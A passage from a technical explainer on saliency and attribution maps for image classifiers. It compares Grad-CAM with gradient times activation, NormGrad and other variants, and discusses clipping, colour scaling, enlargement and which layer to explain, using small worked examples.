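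In exact arithmetic, a small factor would barely affect a single map, because it is the same at every position and rescaling removes it. But Cai shows an example with a photograph of an axolotl, to which ResNet-18 gave a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The Grad-CAM map for the probability didn't highlight the animal, although the map for the class score did. Rounding may be the cause, because 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish such a probability from 1 and so computes $1-p$ as zero. Some programs also add a small constant to the denominator when they rescale, which would leave a map this faint close to zero.

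The same problem occurs in language models. The attribution method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains a language model's pre-softmax scores, partly because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word.

### Why this class and not that one

The bracketed term in the last formula is useful, even though the factor in front of it is not. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that a class-score map may highlight features that support several classes. Fur raises the score for many animals, so it can dominate the map for "tiger cat" without explaining why the network scored that class above "lynx".

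Using $S_1 - S_2$ as the scalar compares two classes in one backward pass. The result equals the map for class 1 minus the map for class 2. The network's probability for class 1 is $e^{S_1 - S_2}$ times its probability for class 2. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases this kind of question as "Why P, rather than Q?" and answers it with a method built on Grad-CAM.

The Lucid notebook prints scores for two classes for each of six groups, ordered roughly from left to right across the photograph. The last column here gives the difference between the two classes' scores, to show what subtraction can change.

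| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Group 4 supports both classes almost equally, so it barely affects the choice between them. Group 3 counts against both, but more strongly against the cat, so it favours the dog in the comparison. A reader who saw only the difference might assume that group 3 had detected part of a dog, so it helps to show the two separate maps as well.

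To compare one class with all the others, use the log-odds

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = S_c - \ln\sum_{k \neq c} e^{S_k}$$

and calculate it from the class scores, as on the right-hand side. Its map is exactly the bracket in the formula for the probability, without the vanishing factor. With two classes it reduces to $S_1 - S_2$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contains a similar argument about tracing a language model's output to its training documents: the gradient of the log probability carries a factor of $1-p$, but the gradient of the log-odds does not vanish in this way. Cai's own solution is to use $S_c + \ln p_c$ as the scalar. That prevents the map from vanishing, but the part that compares classes still has a factor of $1-p_c$, so for a very confident prediction the map is almost the plain class-score map.

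Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested the comparison with gradient times activation itself. They used a VGG-16 fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species and chose images for which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions with positive scores, then recalculated the probabilities of the top two species relative to each other. The second species' relative probability was 0.288 before blurring, 0.560 with the class-score map and 0.738 with the probability map. The top species' fell from 0.712 to 0.695 with the class-score map but rose to 0.789 with the probability map.

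This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test scores maps on changes in probability and one of the maps is computed from the probability. Eriksson and colleagues make the same criticism and call the result expected. The result still shows that the choice of scalar matters when two classes are close. When the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, keeping the positive regions of a Grad-CAM map gave almost the same result for either scalar (0.981 for the class score and 0.979 for the probability), although the negative regions still differed somewhat.

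I see little reason to explain the probability directly.

### Signs, colours and scale

Many published maps show only positive scores. Draelos and Carin follow the usual Grad-CAM practice of setting negative scores to zero and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1. In the 2 × 2 example, clipping gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

After clipping, a position that lowered the class score looks the same as one with a score of zero. Clipping also raises the total from 3.5 to 4.5, so any check of the total has to use the unclipped scores.

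Clipping can hide a large part of the map. When Eriksson and colleagues left it out, the negative areas in their Grad-CAM maps were much larger than the positive ones for every image they showed. If clipping is necessary, it should come after the sum over channels, as Cai also argues. At the bottom right of the example, clipping each product first would replace −3 + 2 with 0 + 2, so a position that lowered the score would appear to support the class. Some variants of the method clip first, so they compute something other than the position score.

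A diverging colour scale keeps the signs visible. It has a neutral colour at zero, one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones, and its upper and lower limits are equally far from zero. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, uses such a scale by default for values that can be positive or negative.

Rescaling each map to its own range causes a different problem. If every score in the example were a hundred times smaller, the rescaled picture would look exactly the same. A map with hardly any evidence for the class gets the same brightest colour as one with a great deal, so a reader can't use the colours to compare images. It is worse to rescale from the minimum to the maximum without clipping. The example then becomes

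$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.86 \\ 0.29 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a position score of zero looks like mild support. If all the scores were negative, the least negative one would become the brightest spot on the map.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends normalising a whole set of maps by the same value. This could be the largest score in the set, but a single outlier could then make everything else look pale, a problem that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes. The paper therefore uses the 99th percentile over the set. For signed scores, the percentile should come from their absolute values. Using the whole set matters more than usual with hidden layers, because a 7 × 7 map has only 49 cells. Its 99th percentile, by the usual interpolation, is about halfway between the two largest values, so it gives little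 protection against an outlier.

Even with a shared scale, values from different maps are comparable only when the maps are computed from the same kind of scalar. A map in units of class score and a map in units of probability need separate scales.

### Enlarging the grid

When a 7 × 7 map is laid over a 224 × 224 image, its 49 numbers must cover 50,176 pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour enlargement, gives every pixel the value of its cell, so the map appears as squares of 32 × 32 pixels. The Lucid notebook displays its groups' spatial patterns this way. The squares look crude, but they show the grid's true resolution.

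Most maps use smooth enlargement instead. Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. In the example, the point midway between the top right cell (2) and the bottom right cell (−1) gets a value of 0.5, although the network has no activations there and nobody has calculated a score for it. The smooth contours may seem to follow the outline of an animal, but the animal's outline had no part in drawing them. (Nor do the squares mark exactly which pixels influenced a cell, because each cell usually depends on a much larger area of the image.)

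The order of clipping and enlarging also changes the picture. If negative scores are set to zero before the map is enlarged, the midpoint in the example has a value of 1 instead of 0.5, and the positive area reaches the centre of the bottom right cell instead of stopping two thirds of the way there. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, clips first. It removes negative scores, divides by the 99th percentile, enlarges the map with bicubic interpolation, and then limits the values to between 0 and 1. Bicubic interpolation fits curves that can overshoot the original values, so the last step also removes any new negatives.

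Few papers describe their display this fully. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced most of Wang and Wang's numerical results but could not produce similar-looking heatmaps. They suspected that the display differed but couldn't confirm it, because Wang and Wang didn't describe how they made their heatmaps.

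## Turning channel scores into one number per position

Multiplying gradients by activations gives one number per channel at every position, but a map needs a single number per position. The simplest way to combine the channels is to add their products. Other published methods combine them differently, and the choice of method can change how the positions rank. Below, $g_{ijk}$ denotes the sensitivity $\partial S/\partial a_{ijk}$.

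### Extracting each position's contribution

Rebuffi and colleagues divide map-making into two phases, extraction and aggregation. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient with respect to a weight is a sum with one term per position. Each term measures how much its position would raise or lower the weight in a training step. Extraction computes these terms, and aggregation reduces all the terms at a position to one number.

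The point that someone wants to inspect may not have suitable weights, so they imagine inserting a layer there that leaves its input unchanged. The terms depend on the kind of layer:

- A bias layer adds a constant to each channel, here zero. The position's term for channel $k$ is $g_{ijk}$.
- A scaling layer is the multiply-by-one layer described earlier. The term is $g_{ijk}\,a_{ijk}$.
- A 1 × 1 convolution replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all the channels at the same position, with weights that happen to reproduce the input. The term for the weight from channel $l$ to channel $k$ is $g_{ijk}\,a_{ijl}$, so 512 channels give 262,144 terms at every position.

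The paper that introduced NormGrad also tests whether the imaginary layer distorts the result. It compares NormGrad maps made with that layer to maps made from the network's real convolutions. Across 50,000 ImageNet images, the average correlation was between 94% and 99%, depending on the layer.

The examples below use gradients of the class score instead of their training loss, so that the numbers are comparable with the position scores.

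### Sums, maxima and norms

Summing the scaling layer's terms across channels gives gradient times activation. Taking the largest absolute value of the bias layer's terms across channels gives the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues.

The terms of the convolution form a matrix, and adding up its entries would mix effects on different output channels. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore take its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which splits into two factors:

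$$\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l (g_{ijk}\,a_{ijl})^2} = \lVert g_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert a_{ij}\rVert$$

NormGrad scores each position by multiplying the norm of its gradient vector by the norm of its activation vector. A variant, selective NormGrad, uses the scaling layer's per-channel products of gradient and activation. It discards the negative products and takes the norm of the rest.

The table applies each rule to the 2 × 2 example from the previous section.

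| Rule | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Largest absolute gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| NormGrad | 2.5 | 8.25 | 3 | 7.07 |
| Selective NormGrad | 2.06 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Rebuffi and colleagues compare the sum to a vote among the channels. The sum shows whether the positive or negative products are larger overall and by how much, but not how large they were before they cancelled. A position with products of 50 and −50 would score 0, the same as a position where nothing was active. A simple remedy is to sum the positive and negative products separately and show both maps. Adding the two maps still gives the position score.

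The maximum gradient size across channels shows where the network is most sensitive to any one channel. It ignores the other channels and, like any map of gradient sizes, omits the gradient's sign and the activation.

Taking a norm prevents cancellation between channels but discards the sign. The bottom right has the second-highest NormGrad value, and the map does not show that this position lowered the class score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of a position score is at most the NormGrad value, so a low NormGrad value guarantees a small position score, but a high one does not guarantee a large one. The bottom left gets 3 even though both of its gradient-times-activation products are zero, because NormGrad also multiplies the activation of channel 1 by the gradient of channel 2. This cross-channel term is relevant to how training would change a weight between the two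 channels, but it is not part of any estimate of what the position contributed to $S$.

NormGrad also depends on the arbitrary units of the channels. If channel 1's activations are multiplied by 10 and its gradients are divided by 10, the network's output doesn't change, but the NormGrad values become 10.2, 2.2, 30 and 60.1, and the top right falls from first place to last. The sum and selective NormGrad stay the same because they use only products within a channel.

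Rebuffi and colleagues introduced the selective version because NormGrad highlights both positions that count for a class and positions that count against it. To measure how much the choice of class affects each map, they also correlated the maps for VGG-16's most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. Methods that sum over channels gave negative correlations. They attribute this to the voting, explaining that the network had learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

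Part of that opposition may come from the loss. When the top class's score rises, the loss for the least probable class rises and the loss for the top class falls. If both maps come from losses, evidence for the top class therefore appears in them with opposite signs, even if the two classes are unrelated. The test still shows that summing the channel scores preserves a distinction that taking their norm removes.

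### Grad-CAM averages the gradient first

Grad-CAM does not generally fit the two-phase account, because it averages the gradients over positions before it uses the activations. With $N$ positions in the grid, the weight of channel $k$ and the resulting map are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} g_{ijk}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\,a_{ijk}\Big)$$

In the example, the gradients of channel 1 are 1, 2, 0 and −1, with an average of 0.5. Those of channel 2 average 1.5. The map is

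$$0.5\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + 1.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 6 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right had a position score of −1 and now scores 3, more than the top left, which used to rank first. The map's scores sum to 12, while the position scores sum to 3.5.

Selvaraju and colleagues averaged the gradients over positions to keep CAM's form, with one weight per channel, when they extended it to other architectures as Grad-CAM. They describe $\alpha_k$ as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network after the chosen layer, and as the importance of the feature map for the class. They also tried the maximum of the gradients, which worked less well. They applied a final ReLU because they were interested only in features that support the class. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects and were worse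 at locating the right one.

To show evidence against a class, the Grad-CAM paper proposes reversing the sign of the gradients and computing the map again. This gives the part of the map that the ReLU had removed. In the example, the reversed map is blank because every Grad-CAM value was positive. The bottom right did lower the class score, but averaging the gradients had removed that evidence before the ReLU was applied.

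### One weight per channel

Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's feature map by a constant weight. Draelos and Carin point out that the result must therefore keep the feature map's proportions, and either keep all of its signs or reverse all of them. After a ReLU no activations are negative, so wherever a channel is active, it supports the class if its weight is positive and opposes the class if its weight is negative.

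The same channel may raise the class score at some positions and lower it at others. In the example, channel 1 adds 2 to the score at the top left and subtracts 3 at the bottom right. Grad-CAM averages the channel's gradient over all positions, so it gives 1 and 1.5 instead. *MetaCAM* (2023), a paper on combining several such maps, also reports that averaging can turn a negative gradient into a positive one and highlight the wrong area.

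For example, suppose a channel detects smooth blue surfaces and the next layer is fully connected, with a separate weight for every position. Training might give the channel a positive weight for "airplane" near the top of a photograph, where blue is often sky, and a negative weight near the bottom, where it is more often water. The average of these weights would not describe the channel's effect in either place. In earlier layers, the gradient can vary between positions even without separate weights, because later convolutions combine the channel with its surroundings and different ReLUs are active in different places.

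Before clipping, the two maps differ at a position by

$$P_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_k\,a_{ijk} = \sum_k (g_{ijk} - \alpha_k)\,a_{ijk}$$

A channel adds to the difference only where it is active and its gradient differs from the channel's average gradient. If global average pooling and a single layer of class weights follow, the gradient is the same at every position and the difference is zero. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that this holds for the last convolutional layer of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet in their standard forms. Both methods therefore give the same map for that layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. The choice matters in networks such as VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers at the end, and in the earlier layers of almost any network. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor maps at earlier layers to the averaging, which gives every position the same weights regardless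 of what it contains.

### Grad-CAM as a Taylor term in pooled features

Grad-CAM does have a derivation like the one for position scores, with each channel's average in place of its separate activations. Let $F_k$ be the average activation of channel $k$ over the grid, and suppose that the class score depends on the layer only through these averages, so that $S = h(F_1, \dots, F_K)$. Deng and colleagues, in their general Taylor framework, prove that

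$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial F_k}\,F_k = \alpha_k \sum_{i,j} a_{ijk}$$

The left-hand side is the first-order estimate of how much $S$ would fall if the channel's average went to zero. The right-hand side is the channel's total in the Grad-CAM map before clipping. Grad-CAM divides that total among the positions in proportion to their activations.

Most networks do not meet the assumption. In a VGG-16, for example, moving a channel's activations around the grid changes the class score but leaves every $F_k$ the same, so no such function $h$ exists. The right-hand side still has a meaning. $N\alpha_k$ is the rate at which $S$ changes when every activation in the channel rises by the same amount, so multiplying it by $F_k$ estimates how much $S$ would fall if every activation were lowered by the channel's average.

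For channel 1 the average is 1.5, and lowering all four activations by that amount gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first-order estimate is that $S$ would fall by 3, the channel's total in the Grad-CAM map. But the channel is still present in the new grid. Two of its activations are negative, which a ReLU could never produce, and the bottom right is still active. The channel's gradient-times-activation products add up to −1, so setting the channel to zero would raise $S$ by an estimated 1, which suggests that the channel lowered $S$ rather than raised it.

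Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, extend the result to single activations. They replace the network with a linear model of the pooled features and show that $\alpha_k a_{ijk}$ is a Taylor term of that model. They conclude that Grad-CAM and gradient times input work similarly and differ mainly in the layer they explain. This is true of the linear model, but the conclusion doesn't account for Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over positions. In the network itself, that averaging can make the two methods give different scores for the same layer, as the example shows.

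### How far averaging moves the map

Draelos and Carin measured the difference on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. Standard ResNets and DenseNets would have given identical maps, so they removed the global average pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and connected the last convolutional layer directly to a single fully connected layer. They trained these variants on 7,087 images, starting from convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet, and compared the maps on 1,449 others.

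Each map was compared with the locations the network had used by computing the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, for each image and class. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes with the ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for airplanes with the DenseNet. HiResCAM, which does not average the gradients, had an average distance of 0 for every class.

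The experiment's design guaranteed that zero. It measured "locations used" by each position's sum of weights times activations, which is provably that position's part of the class score in a network of this kind. HiResCAM computes the same sums, so the experiment compared it with itself. The Grad-CAM distances show that averaging changes the map for all 20 classes in both networks, but they are hard to interpret individually because an L2 distance depends on the size of the grid and the scale of the scores. So a distance of 3.03 does not mean that the airplane maps were useless or that the sofa maps were fine.

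Individual cases illustrate the consequences. In one photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted a potted plant and little else, which suggests that the network relied on the plant itself to recognise it. HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene. The averaged Grad-CAM map was more reassuring, which is dangerous when people use such maps to find flaws in a network. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The CT scans were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

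### A classifier that cannot see part of the image

A stronger test is to build a classifier that cannot use part of the image, so that we know this part contributed nothing without needing a second map. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of its input. Most of the CAM-type methods tested could still give positive scores to the unseen part. The paper measured this effect on two datasets made for the purpose and analysed mathematically how Grad-CAM produces it in a simple masked network before training.

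The 2 × 2 example shows how averaging can cause this. Suppose that the rest of the network discards the bottom row, so that all four gradients there are zero:

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel weights are now 0.75 and 0.25. The position scores and the Grad-CAM map are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.75 & 1 \\ 0.75 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

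Grad-CAM gives its highest score to the bottom right, which had no effect on the output. The weights come entirely from the top row, but Grad-CAM applies them wherever the channels are active. Gradient times activation avoids this error because it always gives a discarded activation a score of zero, since the gradient at that position is zero. This guarantee covers positions in the hidden layer but not pixels in the image, because an activation in a row that the network keeps may still depend on pixels further down.

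Masking half of an image is an extreme test, since ordinary classifiers rarely ignore a region completely. The test still rules out the defence that Grad-CAM is just a smoother version of the same information.

### Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Three well-known variants also multiply the activations by a weight and sum over channels, but each computes the weight differently. The table gives the weight on $a_{ijk}$ and the resulting map for the original example, before any final clipping. The last column lists the map's top row, then its bottom row.

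| Method | Weight on $a_{ijk}$ | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | $g_{ijk}$ | 2.5, 2; 0, −1 |
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} g_{ijk}$ | 2.5, 6; 0.5, 3 |
| Grad-CAM++, simplified | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \max(g_{ijk}, 0)$ | 3, 6; 0.75, 3.75 |
| XGrad-CAM | $\sum_{i,j} g_{ijk}a_{ijk} \,\big/ \sum_{i,j} a_{ijk}$ | 0.42, 3; −0.17, 0.25 |
| LayerCAM | $\max(g_{ijk}, 0)$ | 2.5, 2; 0, 2 |

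Grad-CAM++ is meant to cover images with several objects of the same class, where a plain average may favour some of them. Its full weight is

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ijk}\,\max(g_{ijk}, 0)$$

with coefficients $\beta_{ijk}$ computed from higher-order derivatives. (The class score of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no useful higher derivatives, so they have to come from a smooth function of the score, such as its exponential.) According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), this elaborate weighting amounts to discarding the negative gradients before averaging, which is the simplified form in the table.

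*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, credits Grad-CAM++ with better coverage because a single averaged gradient no longer controls the map. But Grad-CAM++ still gives each channel only one weight, so it cannot show that a channel raises the class score in one place and lowers it in another. It also measures contributions less well. The score at the bottom right rises from 3 to 3.75, and a channel that lowers the class score everywhere gets a weight of zero and drops out of the map. The 2022 paper also reports that some programs for ordinary Grad-CAM drop negative gradients, so two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may come from different formulas.

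XGrad-CAM uses the activations as well as the gradients to compute each channel's weight. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) describes the weight as the sum of gradient times activation over the channel. The version in the table also divides by the channel's total activation, which makes the weight an average of the channel's gradients, weighted by activation. The division keeps the map from depending on the channels' arbitrary units. It also makes each channel's total in the map equal the sum of its gradient-times-activation products, so the whole map adds up to 3.5, as the position scores do. Channel 1 gets a negative weight, which matches its overall effect.

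XGrad-CAM gets the total right but distributes it wrongly over the grid. It gives the top right 3 of the 3.5 and the top left only 0.42, although the top left had the highest position score. Like Grad-CAM, it spreads each channel's total in proportion to activation.

LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for every position and sets negative gradients to zero. It was designed to show finer detail than the last layer's coarse grid allows. Earlier layers have finer grids, but a single weight per channel works badly on them. *MetaCAM* and *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) both explain the position-specific weights this way. After a ReLU, the result at each position is the sum of the positive products, which is the supporting half of the position score. This suits outlining an object, where evidence against the class is of little use. It is less accurate as a record of contributions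 because it clips before summing, as described earlier, so the bottom right gets 2 instead of −1.

### Where the variants stand in 2026

The original Grad-CAM remains by far the best known. In July 2025, Omae and Takahashi found 31,032 Google Scholar citations for Grad-CAM, 3,748 for Grad-CAM++, 811 for LayerCAM, 397 for XGrad-CAM and 174 for HiResCAM. Age explains some of the gap, and citations don't measure accuracy, but judging by these counts, an unlabelled heatmap was probably made with the original Grad-CAM formula.

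Eshghi and colleagues find that no weighting rule is at once causally faithful, high-resolution, fast to compute and usable with any model. They say Grad-CAM++ still depends on gradients and on the final layer. They call LayerCAM one of the most influential methods for fine detail, and warn that high-resolution maps in general can amplify noise when they are only weakly linked to the class.

Most newer methods replace the weight with one that takes more computation. Integrated Grad-CAM averages gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at one point. LIFT-CAM approximates Shapley values, which divide an output among features by averaging the effect of adding each feature to different combinations of the others. ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives. Finer-CAM instead explains why one class scores higher than a similar one.

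These methods are hard to rank from their published results because the papers use different datasets and measures. Eshghi and colleagues therefore compare numbers only where the methods share a test procedure. Some tests measure how well a map covers an object, and others measure how much the prediction changes when the highlighted region is removed. A variant that drops all evidence against a class may cover objects well but still give inaccurate scores for each position's contribution.

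## Choosing the layer

The same formula gives a different map at every layer of a network. In many common classifiers, the position scores at one layer add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant. That layer also has the coarsest grid, and its map explains only the last step of the computation. A map at an earlier layer has finer detail and covers more of the computation, but its scores are noisier and usually don't add up to the class score.

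### Where the scores add up exactly

Suppose the chosen grid of activations leads directly to one fully connected layer. The class score is then a weighted sum plus that layer's bias for the class:

$$S = b + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{ijk}\,a_{ijk}$$

The gradient of $S$ with respect to $a_{ijk}$ is the weight $w_{ijk}$, so the position score is $P_{ij} = \sum_k w_{ijk}\,a_{ijk}$. That is exactly the part of the sum that comes from position $(i,j)$, and adding up the whole map gives

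$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} = S - b$$

The scores also divide the total correctly among positions. Because $S$ is linear in these activations, no position's score depends on the others, and zeroing any group of positions lowers $S$ by the sum of their scores. The bias is the same for every image and does not belong to any position. Draelos and Carin, who give this proof, do not claim the same guarantee for earlier layers or for networks that end in several fully connected layers.

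Many classifiers average each channel over the $N$ positions before the final layer. The position scores are then the class activation map divided by $N$, and Grad-CAM gives the same map apart from its final ReLU. The factor $1/N$ matters when the values themselves are used, because on a 7 × 7 grid a map without it sums to 49 times $S - b$.

The proof applies to the activations that the pooling or final layer takes as input. People usually call this input the last convolutional layer, though the term is loose. In a ResNet, it is the output of the last residual block, after the skip connection is added and the last ReLU is applied. In a DenseNet, each convolution adds a few channels to a growing stack, and the input is the whole stack after a final normalisation and ReLU.

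*CASE* (2025), a paper on class-specific maps, used the output of the last convolution in DenseNet-201. It reports fewer than 20 active channels per class there, compared with several hundred in VGG, ResNet and ConvNeXt. The low count is unsurprising because that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels in the final stack. A map of its output therefore leaves out what the other channels contribute. The maps were still highly specific to their classes, and changing the layer within the same network changed their quality. *CASE* concludes that people should choose the layer deliberately instead of following a convention, which seems right.

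### The sum check at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, more of the network lies between the activations and the class score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, treat everything up to the chosen layer as preprocessing and explain only the rest. On this view, only biases after the chosen layer affect whether the scores add up to the class score.

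Take first a ReLU network with no later biases. Multiplying all the chosen activations by a positive number $t$ multiplies every later value by $t$, because convolution, pooling, ReLU and fully connected layers all preserve such a factor. So $S(ta) = t\,S(a)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's identity:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}\,a_{ijk} = S$$

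The left-hand side is the sum of the position scores, so this sum equals the class score at any depth, no matter how many ReLUs follow.

Real networks have biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, handle them by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Scaling the activations and the later biases together again scales $S$, and the same differentiation gives

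$$S = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} + \sum_m \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_m}\,b_m$$

where $m$ runs over all the biases after the chosen layer. Their proof concerns network inputs, but it carries over to any layer once the earlier part counts as preprocessing. When a single linear layer follows, the only later bias for the class is $b$, its gradient is 1, and the formula reduces to the exact case above.

A small example makes the remainder concrete. Let

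$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_p + a_q - 3), \qquad a_p = a_q = 2$$

The ReLU is on, so both gradients are 1 and the position scores are 2 and 2, for a total of 4. The bias is −3 and its gradient is also 1, so the bias term is −3. The position scores and the bias term add up to the class score, $4 - 3 = 1$.

The remainder can differ from the score the network would give if all the layer's activations were zero. In the example, the remainder is −3, but setting both activations to zero gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The remainder also changes from image to image, because a bias contributes to it only while the ReLUs after it are on.

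In an extreme case, the remainder is the entire output. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where its value is 1 but its gradient is zero. The product therefore gives $x$ a score of zero, and the whole output is attributed to a bias, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages from training, is the usual reason for a large remainder. At test time it computes $\gamma(z-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$ from its input $z$, with the other four quantities fixed. Rearranging this gives a weight of $\gamma/\sigma$ and a bias of $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$. Counting only $\beta$ omits the hidden bias $-\gamma\mu/\sigma$, so the sum is wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

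This may be why Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient-times-input maps made them much better at locating objects for a VGG19, but not systematically better for a VGG19 with batch normalisation. They suggest that centring the values around zero makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random, and that the biases then hold the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out other effects of the normalisation.

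ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, breaks the sum in a different way. It applies layer normalisation between the average pooling and the class weights, subtracting the mean of the pooled channels and dividing by their standard deviation. Doubling every activation in the last grid therefore leaves the class score unchanged. By the argument that led to Euler's identity, the position scores there must add up to zero, whatever the value of $S$ (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Because positive and negative scores cancel in every such map, large negative areas result from the architecture and are not a sign of doubt about the class.

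In a ReLU network, the identity can be used to test a program. The class score should equal the total of the map plus the bias term, to within rounding error, when all three are computed separately. If it doesn't, the activations and gradients may come from different points in the network, or there may be a route around the chosen layer. For example, the skip connection in a residual block carries the block's input past the convolutions inside it, so the scores at one of those convolutions need not add up to $S$ even without biases.

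Passing the test does not show that the scores are divided correctly among the positions. A program that assigned all of $S$ to the top left corner would pass the simplest version of the test. XGrad-CAM, described earlier, gets the same total as the position scores but distributes it differently. Gradient times activation can also give misleading scores even when they add up to $S$. If $S = \max(a_p, a_q)$ with activations of 5 and 4.9, the scores are 5 and 0, but removing $p$ would lower $S$ by only 0.1, because the maximum would then be $a_q$.

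The map can also include bias terms. A convolution adds its bias at every position, so its bias term splits into a grid. Srinivas and Fleuret add these grids from all the convolutional layers to a map of gradient times input, and call the result FullGrad. The raw terms sum to the class score if the biases of fully connected layers are included, but those biases have no position and can't go on the map. The published version also takes absolute values and rescales each grid before adding. This produces sharper pictures, but the values no longer sum to the class score. FullGrad is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants signed contributions that add up to that score.

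### Coarse late maps and fine early ones

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that for a 224 × 224 pixel image, the deep layers of common networks have grids of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, while shallow layers may have 56 × 56. Each cell of a 56 × 56 grid corresponds to only 4 × 4 pixels. The paper gives the example of a dermatologist who needs to examine the irregular border of a skin lesion and can't do so with a blob over the general area of the mole.

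Shallow layers have a finer grid but less specific features. They detect edges and textures, which are useful for nearly every class. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and found that its accuracy generally rose with depth. The activations in an early layer therefore do little to distinguish classes, and the map depends on the gradients for that distinction. These gradients have passed back through many layers, and Eshghi and colleagues note that they can become noisy in shallow ones.

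A less obvious limitation of late maps is that they explain only the last part of the network's computation. In a ResNet-50, an exact map describes the weighted sum computed by the final layer and takes the output of all the other layers with learned weights as given. Rao and colleagues point out that explaining this last part is much easier than explaining the whole network.

Neighbouring layers can differ too. In *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition*, Bonnard, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG16 with an added penalty that pushed its attribution maps towards facial landmarks, and varied the layer that supplied the maps. The penalty helped most at the last layers. Accuracy dropped at two layers directly before max pooling, where only one activation in each 2 × 2 window receives any gradient, so three quarters of the values in each channel's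 map are zero. The comparison used only the size of the gradient, and it measured how useful a map is for training, not how well it explains a prediction. But gradient times activation has the same zeros, so the pooling layer's output can be a better choice than its input when the finer grid isn't needed.

### The Pointing Game

Rebuffi and colleagues compared layers in 2020 using the Pointing Game. For each object class present in a photograph, the test finds the highest point on the map for that class and counts a hit if the point is on a labelled object of the class or within 15 pixels of one. The final accuracy is the average over classes.

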